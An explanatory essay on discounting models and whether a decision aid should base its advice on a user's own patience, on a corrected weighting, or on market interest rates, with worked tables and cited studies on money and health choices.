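# Should a decision aid model a user's patience or recommend it? Descriptive and prescriptive utility in choices over time

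## How choices over time are modelled, and what a decision aid can be asked to do

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that arrive at different dates. Examples include putting money into a pension and undergoing a month of unpleasant treatment for better health next year. People usually give an outcome less weight when it arrives later, which economists and psychologists call discounting. Anyone who advises on such choices has to decide how much discounting to allow, including the designer of a decision aid, which is a tool such as a questionnaire, calculator or language model that advises a user on a choice the user will make.

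Consider a user who can have 100 units of benefit now or 130 units a year from now. Her past choices suggest that she will take the 100. The aid could recommend the 100, on the grounds that how she weighs her present against her future is her business. It could also recommend waiting, on the grounds that 130 is more than 100 and she is the one who will enjoy it. Both recommendations rest on the same facts and differ only in how much weight they give to benefits a year away. The designer has to base that weight either on how the user actually chooses or on a view of how she ought to choose.

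### Discounted utility

Most work on the subject starts from a model that the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. The model takes the utility of what a person gets in each period (a number for how much the outcome is worth to her when it happens), multiplies it by a weight that depends only on the delay, and adds up the results:

U = u(x₀) + D(1)·u(x₁) + D(2)·u(x₂) + …

Here x₀ is what she gets now, x₁ is what she gets one period later, and the discount function D(t) is the weight on an outcome at delay t. The present counts in full, so D(0) = 1. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender compares the discount function to an exchange rate between times. His example is a man called Homer, for whom a doughnut tomorrow is worth half a doughnut today. If Homer has two doughnuts, eating both now gives him 2 units of utility, eating one each day gives 1.5, and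 saving both for tomorrow gives 1.

Samuelson's own version discounts by the same proportion in every period. This is exponential discounting:

D(t) = δᵗ, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ)

The discount factor δ is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each period it is delayed, and ρ is the corresponding discount rate. If Homer values a doughnut tomorrow half as much as one today, he must value a doughnut the day after tomorrow a quarter as much. A factor of 0.93 a year corresponds to a rate of about 7.5 percent.

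The formula is simple because it leaves a lot out. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) lists its assumptions. One is that a person discounts every kind of good at the same rate, bananas and vacations alike. Another is that the value of an outcome in one period does not depend on what happens in the others, so having eaten Italian food last night gives no reason to prefer Thai food tonight. The second assumption is obviously implausible for meals, but a designer who applies the formula to a user's savings or health makes the same assumptions, and they are harder to notice there.

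Psychologists who fitted curves to people's choices often found that discounting is steep over short delays and flatter over long ones. Hyperbolic discounting has this shape, and researchers most often use the version that James Mazur gave in 1987:

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The constant k sets how steep the curve is. Doyle (2013), in *Survey of time preference, delay discounting models*, uses interest to explain how the hyperbolic form differs from the exponential. An exponential discounter treats waiting like an investment that earns compound interest, while a hyperbolic discounter treats it like one that earns simple interest. If $200 becomes $400 in four years, the yearly rate is 19 percent with compound interest and 25 percent with simple interest.

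Economists tend to use a third form, which keeps the exponential curve and adds a single extra drop between the present and everything later:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδᵗ for every later period

A factor β below 1 measures present bias, the extra weight on the immediate present. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this form in 1968 to study altruism between generations. Jon Elster applied it to individuals in 1979, and David Laibson's work in the 1990s made it popular. Suppose, for illustration, that the user in the example has β = 0.75 and δ = 0.93 a year. Her weight on next year is then 0.75 × 0.93, or about 0.70, which amounts to a discount rate of 43 percent for the first year. The rate for each later year is 7.5 percent.

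All three forms can give next year a weight of 0.70. Calibrated to match there, they come apart as the delay grows:

| Delay | Exponential (δ = 0.6975) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.434) | β–δ (β = 0.75, δ = 0.93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 5 years | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

A designer who has seen only the user's one-year choices knows very little about how she weighs a pension. When the β–δ and exponential forms are both fitted to those choices, the β–δ form gives a benefit ten years away more than ten times as much weight as the exponential form does.

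The forms also differ in what they imply about plans. If this user is offered 100 units in one year or 130 in two, her β–δ weights make the 100 worth about 70 to her today and the 130 about 84, so she plans to wait. A year later, if she discounts from her new present in the same way, the 100 is immediate and the 130, now a year off, is worth about 91, so she takes the 100. Her preferences lack time consistency, which requires that she still prefer her original plan when its date arrives, if nothing else has changed. An exponential discounter with a fixed rate never reverses in this way. Robert Strotz showed this in the 1950s, and much of the case for exponential discounting as a rational standard rests on his result.

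### What counts as pure time preference

A person can want something sooner for many reasons, and most of them don't involve caring less about the future. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" to cover all the reasons and "time preference" for the preference for utility now over utility later. Pure time preference is caring less about an outcome only because it is later, and not because of risk, interest, changed needs or the like. William Stanley Jevons drew part of this distinction in 1871. As Callender recounts, Jevons multiplied the marginal utility of each future pleasure by its probability and by a fraction for its remoteness in time. Jevons thought that a person of perfect good sense would keep the probability and drop the fraction for remoteness.

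Risk is the easiest of the other reasons to mistake for impatience, because a promised later payment might never arrive. In 1995 Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma asked one group to choose between 100 Dutch florins immediately and 110 florins in a month, and 82 percent chose the 100. Another group chose between a 50 percent chance of each, and only 39 percent chose the earlier payment. If the first group had considered only the month's delay, halving the chance of both payments should have made no difference. Part of their apparent impatience was probably a preference for the certainty of immediate payment.

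Interest is another reason to prefer money sooner. A person who cares about her later self exactly as much as her present one may still prefer $100 now to $200 in ten years because she plans to invest the $100. At any return above about 7.2 percent a year, she would end up with more than $200.

Measured discount rates also depend on diminishing marginal utility, the tendency of each extra unit of a good to add less utility than the one before. Someone who is indifferent between $100 this year and $200 next year has a discount rate of 100 percent in dollars. But if her utility is proportional to the square root of the amount, $200 is only 1.41 times as good as $100, and she discounts utility at 41 percent. In 1996, Gretchen Chapman measured people's utility for money separately and found substantially lower discount rates after correcting for it.

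Expected changes in a person's needs can also give them reason to prefer money sooner or later. A student who expects a salary in three years can sensibly prefer $1,000 today to $1,000 then, because the money will help her less once she is comfortable. Someone who expects large medical bills in three years has reason to prefer the later payment.

People's actual answers mix these reasons together. In a 1989 study by Uri Benzion and colleagues, respondents who had lived through three-digit inflation imagined that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds. They named the later sum that would make up for the delay, and their answers implied yearly discount rates between 9 and 60 percent. Frederick and colleagues think that correcting these rates for risk, inflation, interest and expected wealth might leave no pure time preference.

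A decision aid can use this separation by asking the user directly about most of these things, including how likely the later payment is, what interest she can earn and what she expects to need. It can then enter each one separately in the calculation. If the designer instead fits one discount rate to the user's past choices about money and then adds an allowance for risk, the calculation counts the risk twice.

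The example of 100 units now against 130 later excludes all this by stipulation. The units measure benefit, so they already account for diminishing returns and changed needs. Both amounts are certain, and nobody can lend benefit at interest. That leaves only the discount function and the question of whose it should be.

### Describing, judging and advising

According to Frederick and colleagues, economists accepted Samuelson's formula almost from the beginning as both an accurate account of how people behave and a valid standard for public policy. Samuelson had offered it as neither. He wrote that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed," and added that the idea of drawing ethical judgements of policy from such an exercise deserved the impatience of modern economists. He also called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum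 of this kind. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's real aim was to measure utility on a scale where differences are meaningful. For that he needed a situation that would force people to compare differences in utility, and he chose the spreading of an income over time, which brought in discounting as a by-product.

His disclaimer means that anyone who later defended exponential discounting as rational needed a separate argument, but it does not refute them. The formula requires a discount rate, but nothing in it determines whether to use the rate a person has or the rate she should have.

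Decision theorists had long separated descriptive questions, about how people choose, from normative ones, about how a rational person would choose. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky added prescriptive questions, about what would help an actual person, with limited attention and mixed feelings, to choose better. They proposed a different test for each kind of model, so a model can pass one test and fail another. A descriptive model should match observed choices, a normative model should be an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive model should help people make better decisions.

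They were writing about choices under uncertainty, but one of their examples is also a choice over time. Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to pick one of two treatments. With treatment A, 10 people in 100 die during the treatment and 38 are alive after five years. With treatment B, nobody dies during the treatment, but only 26 are alive after five years. When the researchers gave the figures as deaths, 61 percent preferred B, compared with 37 percent when they gave the same figures as survivals. A good descriptive model has to reproduce that gap. Under most normative theories the gap should not exist, because the wording doesn't change the outcomes, but that doesn't settle which treatment to choose. An adviser still has to decide what to show the patient and what to do when the answers conflict. Most subjects who saw that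 their answers were inconsistent were inclined to change one but were unsure which.

Advice need not simply repeat a normative theory, either. Bell and colleagues accept that for some people the wise prescription is to carry on as they are. But an adviser who wants to improve decisions needs some idea of what a better decision is. Baron (2012) argues in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* that the main function of normative models is to supply this criterion.

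Applied to patience, the division gives two kinds of utility model that a decision aid might contain. A descriptive utility is fitted to predict what the user in fact chooses. A prescriptive utility is for telling the user what to choose, and it may depart from what she would choose unaided. It may also coincide with the descriptive one, if the designer concludes that the user's own weights ought to govern the advice. That conclusion needs a defence like any other, because a forecast that she will take the 100 is not yet a reason for her to take it. (Climate economists use "descriptive" and "prescriptive" for a different, social question, whether the discount rate in climate policy should come from market behaviour or from moral reasoning, a usage that Kelleher and Wagner (2018) trace to a 1996 contribution by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues to a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate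 Change.)

### The same offer under different weights

The user's β of 0.75 and δ of 0.93 determine what an aid would recommend under three of the disputed positions. The aid could discount next year as she does. It could remove her present bias but keep the rest of her discounting, by setting β to 1. Or it could follow temporal neutrality, the view that the date of a benefit is not in itself a reason to value it less, and set both factors to 1. The table gives the present value of later offers of 130 and 105 under each position, to be compared with 100 now.

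| Weight on next year | Value of 130 | Advice | Value of 105 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own, βδ = 0.6975 | 91 | Take the 100 | 73 | Take the 100 |
| Present bias removed, δ = 0.93 | 121 | Wait | 98 | Take the 100 |
| Temporal neutrality, 1 | 130 | Wait | 105 | Wait |

With 130 on offer, only an aid that copies the user's patience recommends taking the 100. With 105 on offer, an aid that removes her present bias also recommends the 100, and only a neutral aid recommends waiting. Dividing 100 by each weight gives the amount above which each chooser waits: about 143 units for the user as modelled, about 107.5 for the user without her present bias, and 100 for a neutral chooser. Outside the range from 100 to 143, all three methods give the same advice, so the designer need not choose between them. Inside it, the advice depends on the method, and more detail about the offer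 will not settle which method to use.

The middle row assumes that β is a mistake and δ is a genuine preference. Whether the steep early drop is an error is disputed, even though the algebra makes the split look natural. Someone could equally hold that both factors are errors or that neither is.

Requiring time consistency would not settle the advice either. Suppose a second user discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.6975 a year. She values the 130 at 91, as the first user does, and takes the 100. But she never reverses a plan and has no present bias for an aid to remove, so a designer who wants the aid to tell her to wait needs a reason to object to how impatient she is.

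## The case for modelling the user's own patience

The simplest position is that the designer should accept the user's own patience rather than look for a reason to object to it. The second user both gives up the 130 units and enjoys the 100. If next year counts for about 70 percent as much as this year to her, the aid should work out which option is best on that weighting and tell her. Defenders of this view argue that the user knows things about her life that the aid does not, and that the trade-off would be hers to make even if the aid knew everything.

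### What the user knows

Impatience often has a good reason that an outsider can't see. In *The theory of interest* (1930), the American economist Irving Fisher argued that a small income makes a person want more income both now and later, but increases the want for present income more. He thought this effect was partly rational, because a person has to survive the present in order to have a future. Someone with a single loaf of bread would not set it aside for next year "even if the rate of interest were 1000 per cent". He thought it was also partly irrational, because poverty tends to "relax foresight and self-control". Both causes lead to the same choice, so a poor user's decision to take the early payment is not enough for an aid to identify the cause.

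A short life expectancy works in a similar way. Fisher's example is a music lover who wants a piano now rather than next year. Either piano will outlast her, so having it now gives her one more year of playing. Fisher's list of the personal characteristics that make people impatient includes short-sightedness, a weak will and "emphasis upon the shortness and uncertainty of his life". The first two are failings, but a seriously ill person may be right to emphasise the shortness of life.

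The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have built a general argument on this kind of ignorance. Their 2009 paper, *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, opens with Jeremy Bentham's reply to the complaint that people know too little of themselves: "is it so certain that the legislator must know more?" In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (2021), they argue that researchers learn at best about certain types of people in certain circumstances, and that nobody can predict from this that an intervention will improve on the choices people make from their "own local and tacit knowledge". The economist Robert Sugden, in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioural economics?*, traces the argument to Friedrich Hayek. Much of what a person knows about her own affairs is tacit, meaning that she acts on it but can't put it into words. She therefore can't pass it on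 to a planner, and her behaviour "may be rational in a way that the planner is unable to understand".

All three were writing about governments. A decision aid, unlike a government, can ask the user about things like illness or unpaid rent, but the argument still applies to whatever she can't put into an answer. For example, she may have learned over twenty years how far to trust her brother's promises without being able to state the probability that he will keep one. A discount rate fitted to her choices still reflects that knowledge.

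But the fitted rate holds only while her circumstances stay the same. Fisher noted that a very slight increase in present income is enough to reduce a poor person's impatience enormously. A rate fitted the week before her rent was due could be badly wrong the week after. A rate fitted to how she values her brother's promises would lead an aid to undervalue an insured savings account.

### Whose trade-off it is

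The argument from entitlement would survive even if the tool knew everything about her. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends his 2018 book against other economists who study people's errors. Human beings do not have the consistent preferences that rational choice theory gives them, he writes, and this "is not something that needs to be corrected; it is how we are". He objects to a habit of respecting people's preferences only when they fit a theorist's template. (He also denies that a consistent self lies hidden underneath, which matters more for attempts to correct the user.)

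He illustrates good advice with a financial adviser talking to a 30-year-old client about pensions. The adviser can reasonably tell the client that a larger expected pension is better for her than a smaller one, other things being equal. The adviser doesn't need to judge whether the client should spend it on a world cruise, her children's housing or stray dogs.

In a choice over time, though, other things are not equal, because the larger pension costs the client income now. Sugden's adviser can say that more money at 70 is better than less, but that doesn't settle how much to give up at 30 to get it. If she supplied her own figure, she would be making the kind of judgement Sugden says is not her job. The obvious alternative is to take the figure from the client.

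A decision aid has only its user to convince, whereas welfare economics, on the conventional view that Sugden (2013) examines in *The behavioural economist and the social planner*, advises an imagined planner with the power of a benevolent despot. If the aid tells the user to wait because next year ought to count 93 percent as much as this year, and she doesn't accept that figure, it has given her no reason to wait.

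### From a price list to a recommendation

To act on this view, a designer has to express the user's patience as a number. The standard method in economics, which Cheung (2024) describes in *Time Preference*, is the choice list. The list fixes two dates and the earlier amount, then raises the later amount row by row until the person switches to waiting.

Suppose the first user from the opening example, with her β of 0.75 and δ of 0.93, fills in two lists. Suppose also that each dollar is worth one unit of benefit to her for sums of this size.

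| Later amount | Yearly rate if she finds the two equally good | $100 today, or the later amount in one year | $100 in one year, or the later amount in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0% | Sooner | Sooner |
| $105 | 5% | Sooner | Sooner |
| $110 | 10% | Sooner | Later |
| $120 | 20% | Sooner | Later |
| $130 | 30% | Sooner | Later |
| $140 | 40% | Sooner | Later |
| $150 | 50% | Later | Later |

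On the first list she switches between $140 and $150, so the tool can take the midpoint, $145, as the amount that would make her indifferent. Her implied rate is then 145/100 − 1, or 45 percent a year, and her weight on next year is 100/145, or 0.69. But her answers show only that the rate lies between 40 and 50 percent.

The second list adds a front-end delay, which moves both payments a year later. Now she switches at about $107.50, a rate of 7.5 percent. An exponential discounter with a rate of 45 percent would have switched at $145 again, and a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.45 at about $131. The β–δ form fits both lists. The second list gives δ = 100/107.5, or 0.93, and dividing the first list's discount factor of 0.69 by 0.93 gives β = 0.74, close to her true 0.75.

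With a fitted function, the tool can rank options it has never asked her about. Say she can have $500 now, $600 in one year or $900 in three years. Her weights make these worth $500, $413 and $536 today, so the aid recommends the $900. A tool that had only the first list and assumed exponential discounting would value the $900 at $295 and rank it last. Both tools are meant to follow her own patience, but the one without the second list would get it wrong.

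The designer can shorten the procedure by using a staircase, which raises the later amount each time the user chooses the sooner payment and lowers it each time she chooses to wait. Five such questions are enough to sort people into 32 ranges. Economists who pay participants according to their answers distrust staircases, because a participant might misreport early on to get better offers later. The user of a decision aid isn't paid for her answers, so she doesn't have this incentive. Hypothetical questions are probably good enough, too. Cheung cites one meta-analysis in which using hypothetical rewards made no difference to estimates of impatience, and another that found the same for present bias.

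A survey question would be quicker still, but it is a poor substitute. A German household survey asks people whether they are generally impatient or always show great patience. Their answers predict their choices on a paid list, but the correlation is only 0.15, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation between people. When Armin Falk and colleagues tested a range of survey measures in 2023, the best predictor of paid choices was a hypothetical version of the same choices, and a five-step staircase did nearly as well. Asking people how willing they are to give something up today for a larger future benefit added some information. An aid could use such a question as a check on the list, but it can't derive one person's discount rate from the answer.

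Researchers can still disagree about what even a careful list has measured. They disagree, for example, about how to correct for diminishing marginal utility. Corrections based on people's choices between gambles lower the estimated discount rates substantially, while those based on choices over time barely change them. Cheung concludes that the field has no "gold standard" for measuring time preference.

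### Money and health

In *A systematic review of unique methods for measuring discount rates*, Lipman and Attema found 83 distinct methods, 75 percent of them for money and 22 percent for health. A designer can't assume that a user has the same rate for both. The review cites a meta-analysis by Jindrich Matousek and colleagues in which people tended to discount health more steeply than money. Some people even prefer to have their good health later, which implies a negative discount rate. Only about a quarter of the methods can record a negative rate, and with the others such a person would appear neutral or slightly impatient.

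Discount rates for health also vary widely between health problems. In *Population-based Time Preferences for Future Health Outcomes*, Ganiats, Carson and colleagues (2000) gave 169 patients in doctors' waiting rooms short descriptions of medical choices. One choice was between a year of relief from migraine now and two years of relief starting later. A patient who values the two options equally when the two years start seven years from now has a discount rate of 10 percent, because 2/(1.10)⁷ is about 1. The researchers estimated a median rate of 116 percent for the group.

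Patients also chose between a sterilisation procedure with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death now and one with a risk of cancer in 20 years. Half would accept a future risk about 1.84 times as large as the present one, which implies a discount rate of about 3 percent a year (the paper gives both 3 and 6.4 percent). Of those who answered a question about chickenpox, 59 percent would expose a young child to it now rather than later, which suggests a negative discount rate.

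These are group rates, so they don't show that any one patient was inconsistent. But the chickenpox answers show what can go wrong when a tool fits a rate without asking for reasons. Ganiats and colleagues suggest that many parents may have wanted to choose when the child would be ill. If a tool recorded that preference as a negative discount rate for health, and then used the rate to advise the same parent to put off migraine treatment, its advice would be based on a misreading of her answer.

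### What patient decision aids do

The idea that the user's own weights should govern the advice is already widely used in medicine. Patient decision aids set out the evidence on each treatment and help patients choose in line with what matters to them. Many include a value-clarification method, an exercise for working out what that is. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials of 43 such methods. In some, the patient rates how important each outcome is. In others, she divides a budget of points among the outcomes or makes a series of choices between imaginary treatments. In one type, multicriteria decision analysis, a program combines her ratings with the facts about each treatment to calculate which one suits her best.

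Researchers then score whether her choice agrees with her values. If she says that avoiding surgery matters most to her and then chooses surgery over an otherwise similar drug treatment, her choice counts as incongruent. Across the 11 trials that reported these counts, Witteman and colleagues found that value-clarification methods reduced the share of incongruent choices by 4 percentage points. Multicriteria decision analysis did better than the other types of method. The methods also slightly reduced decisional conflict, a measure of how uncomfortable people are with a decision.

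Van Til, Peay and colleagues are more cautious in a newer review, *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (2026), which covered 50 studies of methods that put numbers on preferences. The most common method was adaptive conjoint analysis, in which a program chooses each question based on the patient's earlier answers. In 45 of the studies, the tool told patients something about their own preferences, sometimes in phrases such as "your best match is…". But only 11 studies compared the option that a patient's answers predicted with the one she chose or intended to choose, and only two of those recorded her intention both before and after the exercise. Van Til and colleagues call the evidence on effectiveness "limited and mixed". That is compatible with the earlier result, since small studies of varied design could easily miss an effect of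 4 percentage points.

Neither review lists a task for measuring a patient's discount rate among its methods. The nearest is the time trade-off, in which a patient says how many years of life she would give up to avoid living in poor health. Those years come off the end of her life, so a patient who cares little about distant years will give up more of them. Her answer therefore reflects both her dislike of the illness and her impatience. Otherwise, time appears as a feature of the treatment, such as how long its effect lasts. A patient's rating of how important that feature is doesn't show how much less she values a good year ten years from now than one today.

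Decision aids for medical patients are a good precedent for deferring to the user, but they offer few examples of how to measure patience. They also defer to what the patient says matters to her rather than to her past behaviour, and some will show her that the treatment she is leaning towards doesn't fit those priorities.

### One person, many rates

More basically, the user may have no single rate of patience for the tool to find. Prelec and Loewenstein (1997), in *Beyond Time Discounting*, point out that a person who smokes may also save for retirement. Economists tried to infer discount rates from purchases of household appliances, since a buyer who pays more for an efficient model gives up money now to save on energy later. The rates ranged from 5 to 300 percent, depending on the appliance.

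They argue that the discounting model leaves out motives that a better model would include, and they do not conclude that people are incoherent. They compare the exercise to studying people's tastes in food by the first letter of each food's name, which would make someone who likes apples and dislikes abalone look confused.

Choices over time can reflect a liking for sequences that improve. Among people who preferred a French restaurant to a Greek one, 80 percent wanted a French dinner in one month rather than in two. When the choice covered both dinners, a month apart, 57 percent of the same people put the Greek dinner first and saved the French one for last. Most people also say they would rather pay for a holiday in advance, even without a price reduction, so that thoughts of the cost don't spoil it. For durable goods such as washing machines, they prefer to pay in instalments. A tool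 that used only the payment dates would infer a negative discount rate from the holiday and a positive one from the washing machine.

Their remaining explanation needs only one discount function. Suppose that a piece of equipment costs 40 units and returns 90 a year after purchase, and that the buyer discounts hyperbolically with D(t) = 1/(1 + t):

- If she buys now, it is worth −40 + 90/2 = 5 to her today.
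- If she buys next year, it is worth −40/2 + 90/3 = 10.
- If she buys in two years, it is worth −40/3 + 90/4, or about 9.2.

She prefers to wait a year, so judging by this purchase, she looks more than patient. If she were offered a treat that she could enjoy today and pay for later, she would look impatient. Her discount function is the same in both cases, but the order of the costs and benefits differs.

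This is a fair answer to the claim that varying rates prove there is nothing to model, but it is less help to a designer who wants to fit one rate and use it everywhere. Sugden finds it implausible that a normal person with no training in finance values an investment by recalling a personal discount rate and applying it to the cash flow. He is arguing against economists who want to correct people's errors, but his objection applies equally to a tool that fits a rate with the aim of taking people as they are. The tool's defender can reply that the rate only has to summarise the user's choices, not describe her thoughts, but then it should be used only for choices like the ones it summarises.

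That suggests fitting a separate rate for each kind of decision. "Health" is too broad a category, judging by the gap between migraine and sterilisation, so the lists should resemble the decision at hand. The aid can also report a range instead of a single rate. If different lists put a user's rate for money somewhere between 20 and 50 percent, then $160 next year is better than $100 now at every rate in the range, and $115 is worse at every rate. At $130 the answer depends on the rate, and the aid should tell her so rather than use the midpoint to give a definite answer.

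### When the model copies a mistake

The equipment example also shows that an aid can follow a user's preferences exactly at every step and still leave her worse off by her own reckoning. This year the aid calculates that she should buy next year. Next year it repeats the calculation from that date and again advises her to wait a year. She never buys and gets nothing, although on the first day she valued buying at once at 5 units. Even a model that predicts her choices accurately would carry her other mistakes into the advice in the same way, including any impatience that is really confusion about a complicated offer.

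The best reply is to show the user the rate and let her decide whether it is a mistake. The aid could tell her that her answers imply she would turn down $140 next year to have $100 today, and ask whether that is what she wants. It could warn the equipment buyer that she will probably postpone again next year. This fits Sugden's own condition for correcting people, that they must acknowledge the error themselves. He says most consumers would admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably approve of a regulator that makes the important clauses stand out.

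Some evidence supports showing people what their answers imply. In the few studies that compared value-clarification methods directly, Witteman and colleagues found somewhat better results when the method showed patients how each option fitted their stated values, and patients preferred such methods. However, the pooled trials showed no significant difference on this feature. This evidence concerns the features of treatments, so it is only a reasonable guess that showing people a discount rate would also help them.

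The reply does change the original claim. A user who is surprised by her 45 percent and lowers it no longer gets advice based on her past behaviour, and the aid now needs a way to tell whether she has reconsidered or just wants to give the respectable answer. If a user looks at the same figure, remembers the rent and says it is right, the aid should tell her to take the $100.

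## The case for using the interest rate when the choice is about money

The user who needs $100 for the rent may be able to borrow it at 4 percent, wait for the larger payment and use part of that to repay the loan. Fisher argued more generally that someone who can borrow and lend freely at one interest rate should take whichever offer is worth most at that rate, however impatient she is. She can then borrow or save to have the money when she wants it.

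### Choosing the offer first and the spending later

Suppose a user must choose between $100 now and $105 in a year, and she can both save and borrow at 4 percent. The present value of the later payment is the amount she would need to save today to have $105 in a year, which is 105/1.04, or about $101. That is more than $100, so she should choose the later payment. The table shows the most she could spend at each date.

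| | If she spends it all now | If she spends it all next year |
|---|---|---|
| Take $100 now | $100.00 | $104.00 |
| Wait for $105 | $100.96 | $105.00 |

Waiting gives her more in both columns. If she is very impatient, she can borrow $100.96 against the payment and spend it today. A decision aid therefore does not need to model her patience or recommend any. The same reasoning can favour the earlier payment. If the later offer were $103, even the most patient user should take the $100, because it would grow to $104 in the bank.

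Fisher's example is a landowner who can use a plot as a farm, a forest or a mine. The farm yields $450 a year forever. The forest yields nothing for two years, then $300, $400 and finally $500 a year forever. The mine yields $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it runs out. At 5 percent interest, the farm is worth $9,000, the forest $8,820 and the mine $9,110. Even an owner who wants a steady income should choose the mine, because he can lend out most of the early proceeds and receive $455.50 a year forever, $5.50 more than the farm would pay. The ranking changes at lower interest rates, with the farm worth most at 4.5 percent and the forest at 4 percent.

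This result is called the Fisher separation theorem because it separates the choice of an income from the choice of when to spend it. A designer can use it to settle only the first choice. If a 30-year-old asks which of two pension plans to buy for the same contributions, the aid can compare their present values. If she asks how much of her salary to put into a pension, the aid can use the interest rate to calculate how much she would get later for each dollar she gives up, but it still needs a view of her patience to recommend an amount.

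### Which interest rate to use

The right rate depends on what the user would otherwise do with the money. In *DRIFT*, Read, Frederick and Scholten (2012) compare two people who are each offered a 10 percent return for waiting. Mary has savings that earn 3 percent, so she should wait. John has no savings and owes money on a credit card at 18 percent, so he should take the money now and pay off some of his debt.

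For a user who is repaying debt at 25 percent, $105 in a year is worth 105/1.25, or $84, today, so she should take $100 now over $105 in a year. But $130 in a year is worth $104 today, so she should wait for that. If she took the $100 and paid down her debt, she would owe $125 less next year, while waiting would bring her $130. If she wanted to spend $100 today, she could put the purchase on her card, repay $125 out of the $130 and keep $5.

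An aid that copied the patience of the user in the earlier examples would recommend $100 now over $130 next year, since she values next year at about 70 percent of this year. That advice was defensible when the units measured benefit, because nobody can lend benefit. But she can borrow money. If she has enough room on her card, she could borrow $100 now and wait for the $130, so taking the $100 instead costs her $5 and doesn't get her anything sooner.

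A rate of 25 percent is realistic for card debt. The Federal Reserve's *G.19 Consumer Credit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the average rate was 22.15 percent on American card accounts that were charged interest and 11.86 percent on two-year personal loans from banks. If the user could replace her card debt with a loan at 11.86 percent, $115 next year would be worth about $103 to her instead of $92, and the aid should change its advice. It should also tell her about the loan, which would probably save her more than choosing the right payment. Similarly, Read and colleagues note that people commonly keep money in a savings account while they owe money on a card, and the aid should tell these users that they could pay down the debt with their savings.

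### Users who cannot borrow

Fisher called the assumption of free borrowing "a violent one". An owner whose whole wealth was in young forests and who could not borrow against them "would have to starve or give up some of his holdings", whatever their present value. He also explained that credit runs out because borrowers fear that they won't be able to repay, and lenders fear it more. So a person's rate of impatience may still exceed the market rate after she has borrowed all she can.

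Many people are in this position. According to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* (2026), a third of adults applied for credit during the year, and a third of those applicants were refused or approved for less than they asked for.

Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, show how credit limits affect choices about money. They followed 1,013 households in Mali for three consecutive weeks and gave them lists of choices, such as between different sums today and 300 West African francs (about 60 US cents) in a week. People made more impatient choices when they had suffered a financial shock and less impatient ones when they had more savings. Dean and Sautmann conclude that the answers reflect credit and shocks, and may not identify a person's underlying patience.

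The aid has to ask such a user what she needs the money for, because neither the bank's rate nor a rate fitted to last month's choices is adequate. If she will miss a rent payment and owe a $40 late fee without the $100, taking it now is worth at least $140 to her, and she should turn down $130 next year. The aid can calculate this in dollars. But if she would otherwise go a month without heating, the aid has to weigh present hardship against later comfort, which it cannot do using an interest rate.

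### When borrowing costs more than saving earns

Most people who can borrow pay more for credit than they earn on savings. Suppose a user with no savings or debts is choosing between $100 now and a payment in a year, and she could save at 4 percent a year or borrow at 25 percent. She should turn down any later payment below $104, because she could do better by banking the $100. She should wait for any payment above $125, because she could borrow $100 now and have money left after repaying the loan with interest. Between $104 and $125, the advice depends on when she wants to spend the money.

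Suppose she can take $100 today or wait a year for $110. If she wants to spend everything next year, waiting gives her $110 instead of $104. If she wants to spend everything today, waiting gives her only $88, the most she could borrow against the $110. If she wants to spend $50 now, taking the $100 leaves her $52 next year, while waiting leaves $47.50 after she repays the loan. The two choices are equally good if she wants to spend about $29 now. If she wants to spend more than that, she should take the $100. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed unequal rates in 1958. Puu and Ruiz recount in *Investment decisions reconsidered* that he concluded the present-value rule did not work.

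The aid could ask her how much she plans to spend now, which is easier to answer than what her discount rate is. But her plan reflects her patience, so the aid would still rely on her preferences, at least for offers between $104 and $125.

The range where this matters is narrower for many users, some of whom effectively face a single interest rate. Someone with ample savings earning 4 percent can spend $100 of them today and replace it when the later payment arrives, so waiting costs her only the lost interest. Someone with a large card debt at 25 percent effectively earns that rate by repaying it.

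Splitting the money between dates may also be uncommon when the sums are small. Harrison and Swarthout (2011), in *Can Intertemporal Choice Experiments Elicit Time Preferences for Consumption?*, let 60 students divide money between a payment today and a larger one up to six weeks later. In about 81 percent of 4,320 choices, the students put everything, or nearly everything, on one date. But the payments today were at most $60, which is easy to spend at once, and people would probably be more inclined to spread a larger sum, such as an inheritance.

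### Health, free time and other goods without a market

Fisher's argument also applies only to goods that people can move between dates. A patient can't deposit a year of migraine relief and withdraw a longer period later, and she can't borrow next summer's free evenings for this month. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) therefore separates studies of payments at different dates from studies of consumption or effort at different dates.

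Money sometimes provides a way round this. If an employer lets staff buy and sell days of leave, a worker can price a day off this year and a day off next year, then compare the two as she would compare payments. Hiring a cleaner similarly puts a price on free time. Most of what matters in a medical decision has no such market.

When a choice involves both money and health, the aid can use the interest rate for the money and consider health separately. Suppose a treatment costs $500 now or $520 next year, and the user can save and borrow at 4 percent. The present value of $520 next year is $500, so cost gives her no reason to prefer either date. Her choice then depends on whether she would rather have the treatment, and its side effects, this year or next.

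### Do people know the argument?

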